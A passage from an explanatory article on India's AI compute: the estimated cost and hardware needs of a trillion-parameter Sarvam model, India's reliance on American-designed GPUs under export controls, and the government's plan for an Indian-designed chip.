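At 400 trillion operations a second per GPU, that is about 2.1 million H100-hours, or three weeks on 4,096 GPUs. At ₹139 per GPU-hour, it would cost ₹29 crore, not counting trial runs, later training and salaries. Sarvam's first grant was for more than eight times as many GPU-hours.

Using the model would be a bigger problem. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill 13 H100s, so, unlike the upgraded 105B, it could not run on a single workstation card.

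The 105B's results against similar-sized models showed that size does not guarantee quality. A trillion-parameter Sarvam model would appear in the same catalogue as Kimi and DeepSeek, where customers could compare them directly. That comparison would be a fairer test than most of the company's benchmarks. If Sarvam published each model's share of the tokens it sells, the public could see whether Indian developers chose the Indian model over the Chinese ones.

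### Imported chips and the plan for an Indian GPU

American companies designed every type of chip in the mission's pool: Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Google and Amazon. Sarvam's private machines also use American-designed chips. In June, Kumar described the company's new cluster of Nvidia Blackwell GPUs as India's first.

An export ban on chips would work more slowly than June's order. Installed GPUs and the models on them would keep running, but India could not expand its pool or easily replace broken machines. Within about five years, most of its GPUs would be worn out or far behind newer chips. The United States came close to restricting India's supply in 2025. In January, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited most countries, including India, to roughly 50,000 advanced GPUs over three years. The Trump administration announced in May that it would withdraw the rule,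 just before companies had to comply.

The government's long-term answer is an Indian GPU. In early 2025 the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw set a target of having one within three to five years, or between 2028 and 2030. A first chip would probably trail Nvidia's by several generations, but it might still be useful for inference, which is less demanding than training a large model across thousands of GPUs.

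Designing its own chip would remove only part of India's dependence on foreign suppliers. The H100 needs a manufacturing process that few factories outside Taiwan and South Korea can match, and the large chip factory that Tata is building in Gujarat will use much older processes. The fast memory beside the processor comes from two South Korean companies and one American company. Developers would also need software to replace Nvidia's.

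The United States could still block production of an Indian-designed chip made in Taiwan. In 2020 it stopped Taiwan's largest chipmaker from producing Huawei's designs, on the grounds that the chipmaker's factories used American technology. Until India has an alternative, it could protect itself more cheaply by keeping spare GPUs and making sure its models run on AMD's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's. That would guard against a shortage at one supplier, though all three are subject to the same American export controls.
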